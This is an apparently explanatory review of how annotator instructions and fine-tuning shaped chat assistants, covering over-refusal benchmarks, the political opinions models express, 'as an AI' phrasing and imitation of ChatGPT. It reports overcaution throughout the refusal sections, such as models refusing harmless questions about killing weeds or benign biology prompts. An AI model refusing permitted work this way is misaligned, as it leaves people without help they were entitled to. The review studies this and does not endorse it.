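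Over-refusal, or declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, depends heavily on safety examples and system prompts. Fine-tuning also appears to shift the political opinions assistants express, but it is unclear whether the annotators' opinions cause this. Assistants call themselves AI language models partly because developers wanted them to and partly because some assistants were trained on ChatGPT's answers.

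### What developers told annotators to reward

Most developers described a good answer in words close to Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless". They differed more in what they told annotators to do when those aims conflicted.

For InstructGPT's final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A helpful answer addressed the question the user meant to ask, didn't ramble, and didn't assume that "football" meant the American game. A truthful answer corrected false premises. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the assistant should say that she hadn't, instead of replying that the reason was unclear.

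Contractors had prioritized helpfulness when labeling training data, but in this evaluation they usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's workers more freedom, but wrote detailed guidance on honesty and modesty. In one example, about a user who wanted to introduce a new dog to a cat, they praised an answer that advised going slowly and seeing a professional about serious problems. They criticised one in which the assistant claimed to have asked its son Cody, an expert on animals.

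The guidance also said that on sensitive questions the assistant should be especially humble and encourage users to seek expert advice. Workers who followed it would have rewarded referrals to therapy, which some of Anthropic's early assistants overused.

DeepMind wanted Sparrow's answers to be "correct" rather than "honest", and counted any medical advice as a broken rule. Meta asked annotators to write demonstrations for Llama 2-Chat that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer.

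| Assistant | What annotators looked for | What came first in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | helpful, truthful and harmless answers | helpfulness |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation | the same | usually truthfulness and harmlessness |
| Anthropic, April 2022 | the more helpful and honest answer in one task, the more harmful one in the other | no ranking, because the tasks were separate |
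| Sparrow | the best answer in one task, broken rules in the other | no ranking, because the tasks were separate |
| Llama 2-Chat | the more helpful answer in one task, the safer one in the other | harmlessness, in demonstrations for risky prompts |
| Baichuan 2 | helpful and harmless answers | not stated in its report |

OpenAI and DeepMind both credited Anthropic with the three aims, and Baichuan described its principles as "similar to Claude". Meta's terms "truthful" and "harmless" match OpenAI's. But a contractor labelling InstructGPT's training data and one writing Llama 2-Chat's demonstrations would have handled a risky request in opposite ways, so the shared vocabulary doesn't explain how often each assistant refuses.

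### Refusing harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a violent word in an innocent sense, as in killing weeds in a garden. Others concern video games, definitions, historical events or the private details of fictional characters.

A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these safe questions, so the researchers also wrote 200 unsafe ones by changing the safe ones as little as possible. "Kill a Python process", for instance, became "kill a person". They read the replies themselves and counted a reply as a partial refusal if the model both objected and answered. In one such reply, a model asked about killing time at an airport first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time.

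These are the percentages of questions that each model refused:

| Model | System prompt | Safe: full refusal | Safe: partial refusal | Unsafe: full refusal | Unsafe: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Meta's original | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | none | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | none | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | safety instructions | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
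| GPT-4 | standard | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 | 2.0 |

With Meta's system prompt, Llama 2-Chat at least partly refused 60% of the safe questions. It would not give the location of the British prime minister's office, and it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in safe settings such as video games.

Removing the system prompt from Meta's model cut full refusals from 38% to 14%. Adding one to a model from the French developer Mistral increased refusals, even though Mistral described that model as intentionally unmoderated. An assistant can therefore over-refuse because of its instructions alone. Meta removed its system prompt after an early version of the study reporting these results and other criticism.

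Even without a system prompt, Llama 2-Chat refused far more safe questions than Mistral's model. Röttger and colleagues suspect that Llama 2-Chat had learned to react to words such as "killing" instead of to the meaning of the whole sentence. This would happen if such words appeared mostly in harmful requests in Meta's safety data. They couldn't check this because Meta had not published the data.

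GPT-4 refused a narrower range of questions. It fully refused 52% of those about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number, and almost none of the others. OpenAI may have accepted some needless refusals there to be strict about real people's privacy. Both OpenAI and Meta had used RLHF, so the method did not determine how often a model refused needlessly or on which subjects.

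In Meta's own tests, false refusals increased with the amount of safety data. As Touvron and colleagues added more of it, the rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05% on ordinary prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look risky. One of the 210 asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet. A low average rate on ordinary requests can therefore hide frequent refusals of a small class of them.

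Supervised fine-tuning can cause over-refusal even without reinforcement learning. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added safety demonstrations to the supervised fine-tuning data. A few hundred demonstrations, 3% of the data, made a LLaMA model substantially safer, but with too many, the models began refusing safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

### Over-refusal in newer models

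Open models still differ widely. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 of them on OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless prompts that look risky, together with harmful ones. These are five of the results:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
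| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated. Qwen 2.5 had low rates of both, while Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. DeepSeek made its 7B model by fine-tuning a Qwen mathematics model on R1's answers, but that model gave unsafe answers far more often than Qwen 2.5. The gap suggests that the fine-tuning data caused much of the difference, although the two models did not start from exactly the same base.

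Some of the errors resemble those in *XSTest*. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B refused to give a response that might seem discriminatory, apparently just because the message mentioned being Jewish.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family behaved similarly across generations, which they attribute to training after the base model. But their statistical test for refusals fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07), and models in a family often share pretraining data too. Behavior can also change between generations. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which asked models to answer as people from various social groups, found that needless refusals fell almost to zero in later Llama models but rose in Google's Gemma 2. The 9B version of Gemma 2 refused 13% of the time when judging whether text was offensive.

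The leading commercial models now refuse very few of the safe prompts in *XSTest*. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer test of whether models refuse safe prompts. *XSTest* has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on similar prompts. Its scores no longer show how a model will treat less familiar prompts.

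Some models still often refuse biology prompts. On the research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 never refused. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time even on the benign prompts, though there were only 12 of these, each tried five times. Refusal rates also depended on how the prompts were framed. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time with the original framing and 86.7% with another.

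Some refusals in 2026 come from a separate filter that blocks a request before the model can answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system blocked Claude Fable 5 on nearly all of a rare-disease diagnosis test. Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, refused none of it.

*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, had a similar problem with a rule against harmful cyber content. Refusals affected 80% of Claude Fable 5's items and 41% of Claude Fable 5.1's, nearly all under this rule. No other developer's models had such refusals. Jordan counted provider blocks separately from the models' own refusals. A test that combines the two can't show how much of a model's caution came from its training.

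### Whose opinions do assistants express?

For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They compared the probability each model assigned to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, defined by characteristics such as income, religion and politics.

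The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's fine-tuned models were closer to those of liberals and people with more education and higher incomes. Text-davinci-003's answers also varied less than answers within real groups do. For example, it assigned over 99% probability to approving of President Joe Biden. Fine-tuning causes a similar loss of variety in other kinds of answer.

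Santurkar and colleagues noted that the newer models' opinions fit the makeup of InstructGPT's contractors. The evidence for this link is thin. Only 19 contractors answered OpenAI's survey. Of those, about three-quarters were under 35, 89% had a degree, 53% identified as Southeast Asian and 32% as white. The survey didn't ask about politics, religion or income, so the known match between the contractors and the groups in Santurkar's results is mainly in education.

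OpenAI's researchers may have influenced the models' opinions as much as the contractors did. They screened contractors using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgements, and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 without reinforcement learning, so PPO can't explain the change in those models.

Anthropic used a different group of annotators from OpenAI, recruiting US workers on Mechanical Turk. Of the 28 regular workers who answered its survey, including some hired through Upwork, 68% were white and 71% had a degree. At one stage, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. Differences between Claude's opinions and ChatGPT's could come from who the annotators were, but the companies also gave annotators different instructions and used different base models.

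A later paper, David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), supports part of the finding. Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of centre. Five base models did not lean left, but they often failed to answer coherently, so he considered that comparison inconclusive. He also moved a model's political position with a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning, which shows that the choice of training text alone can change the opinions a model expresses.

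Other researchers doubt that multiple-choice surveys measure a model's opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that models favoured certain positions and labels, such as the option marked "A". When they shuffled the options to correct for this, the models' answers came close to random. A model that answers at random will seem to represent whichever group's answers are most evenly divided. This is a serious objection to Santurkar's results for base models, but it doesn't easily explain text-davinci-003's near-unanimous answers.

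In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models also gave different answers when they could reply freely than when they had to choose an option. Survey results may therefore be a poor guide to what an assistant tells a user who asks for help with an essay on immigration.

### "As an AI language model"

Assistants described themselves as AI before ChatGPT existed. In April 2022 Bai and colleagues published a sample in which a user asked whether one skin colour was better. Their model replied that it was "just an AI assistant" and had no opinion. The answer to the same question from Google's LaMDA, which was not trained with RLHF, was that skin colour doesn't make anyone better or worse.

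Anthropic suggested that workers ask its model "Who are you?" or "Do you have a family?" and get it to admit that it was an AI. This was meant to keep the assistant from misleading users about what it was, as were Sparrow's rules against posing as a person. OpenAI's contractors recorded whether InstructGPT's answers expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on their rankings.

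By late 2023, phrases such as "I'm sorry", "as an AI" and "I cannot" were a recognisable feature of refusals. Röttger and colleagues tried a simple program that counted any reply opening with such a phrase as a refusal. On the safe questions, its counts put the models in almost the same order as human readers' judgements did, though it wrongly counted a GPT-4 reply offering condolences to someone whose hamster had died.

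Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals used one short sentence, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", while those of the other models were often long and varied. Meta's and Mistral's models therefore did not simply reproduce GPT-4's way of refusing.

### What imitation training copies

Alpaca and Vicuna show more direct copying, because their developers fine-tuned them on answers from OpenAI's models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied this method in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on different amounts of ChatGPT output.

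Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests of factual knowledge, coding and other skills, imitation closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more general-purpose imitation data made little difference.

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's confident tone and orderly structure, but not the knowledge behind them. They also became less likely to produce toxic text, so training on the answers of another company's model can pass on that company's safety choices. Crowdworkers who judge answers by style can miss factual errors, which is a reason to be cautious about early claims that open models had nearly matched ChatGPT.

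### Copied answers or copied web pages?

A model can also pick up ChatGPT's phrases from the web, even if its developer didn't mean to collect ChatGPT's answers. In December 2023, users noticed that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, had refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that the company had collected some of it by accident.

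ChatGPT output in pretraining data can't explain why Alpaca and Vicuna resemble OpenAI's assistants. Both were built on LLaMA, and most of the web text LLaMA was trained on dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The resemblance must have come mainly from fine-tuning.

Accidental training on chatbot answers from the web is a more plausible explanation for later models. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024, and its base model had been trained on some web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. Deliberately training a model on ChatGPT's answers could cause the same mistake. A model that gives the wrong name has probably learned from text by or about the other assistant, but an outsider can't tell whether that text came from the web or from a fine-tuning set without the training data, or at least a version of the model from before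 fine-tuning.
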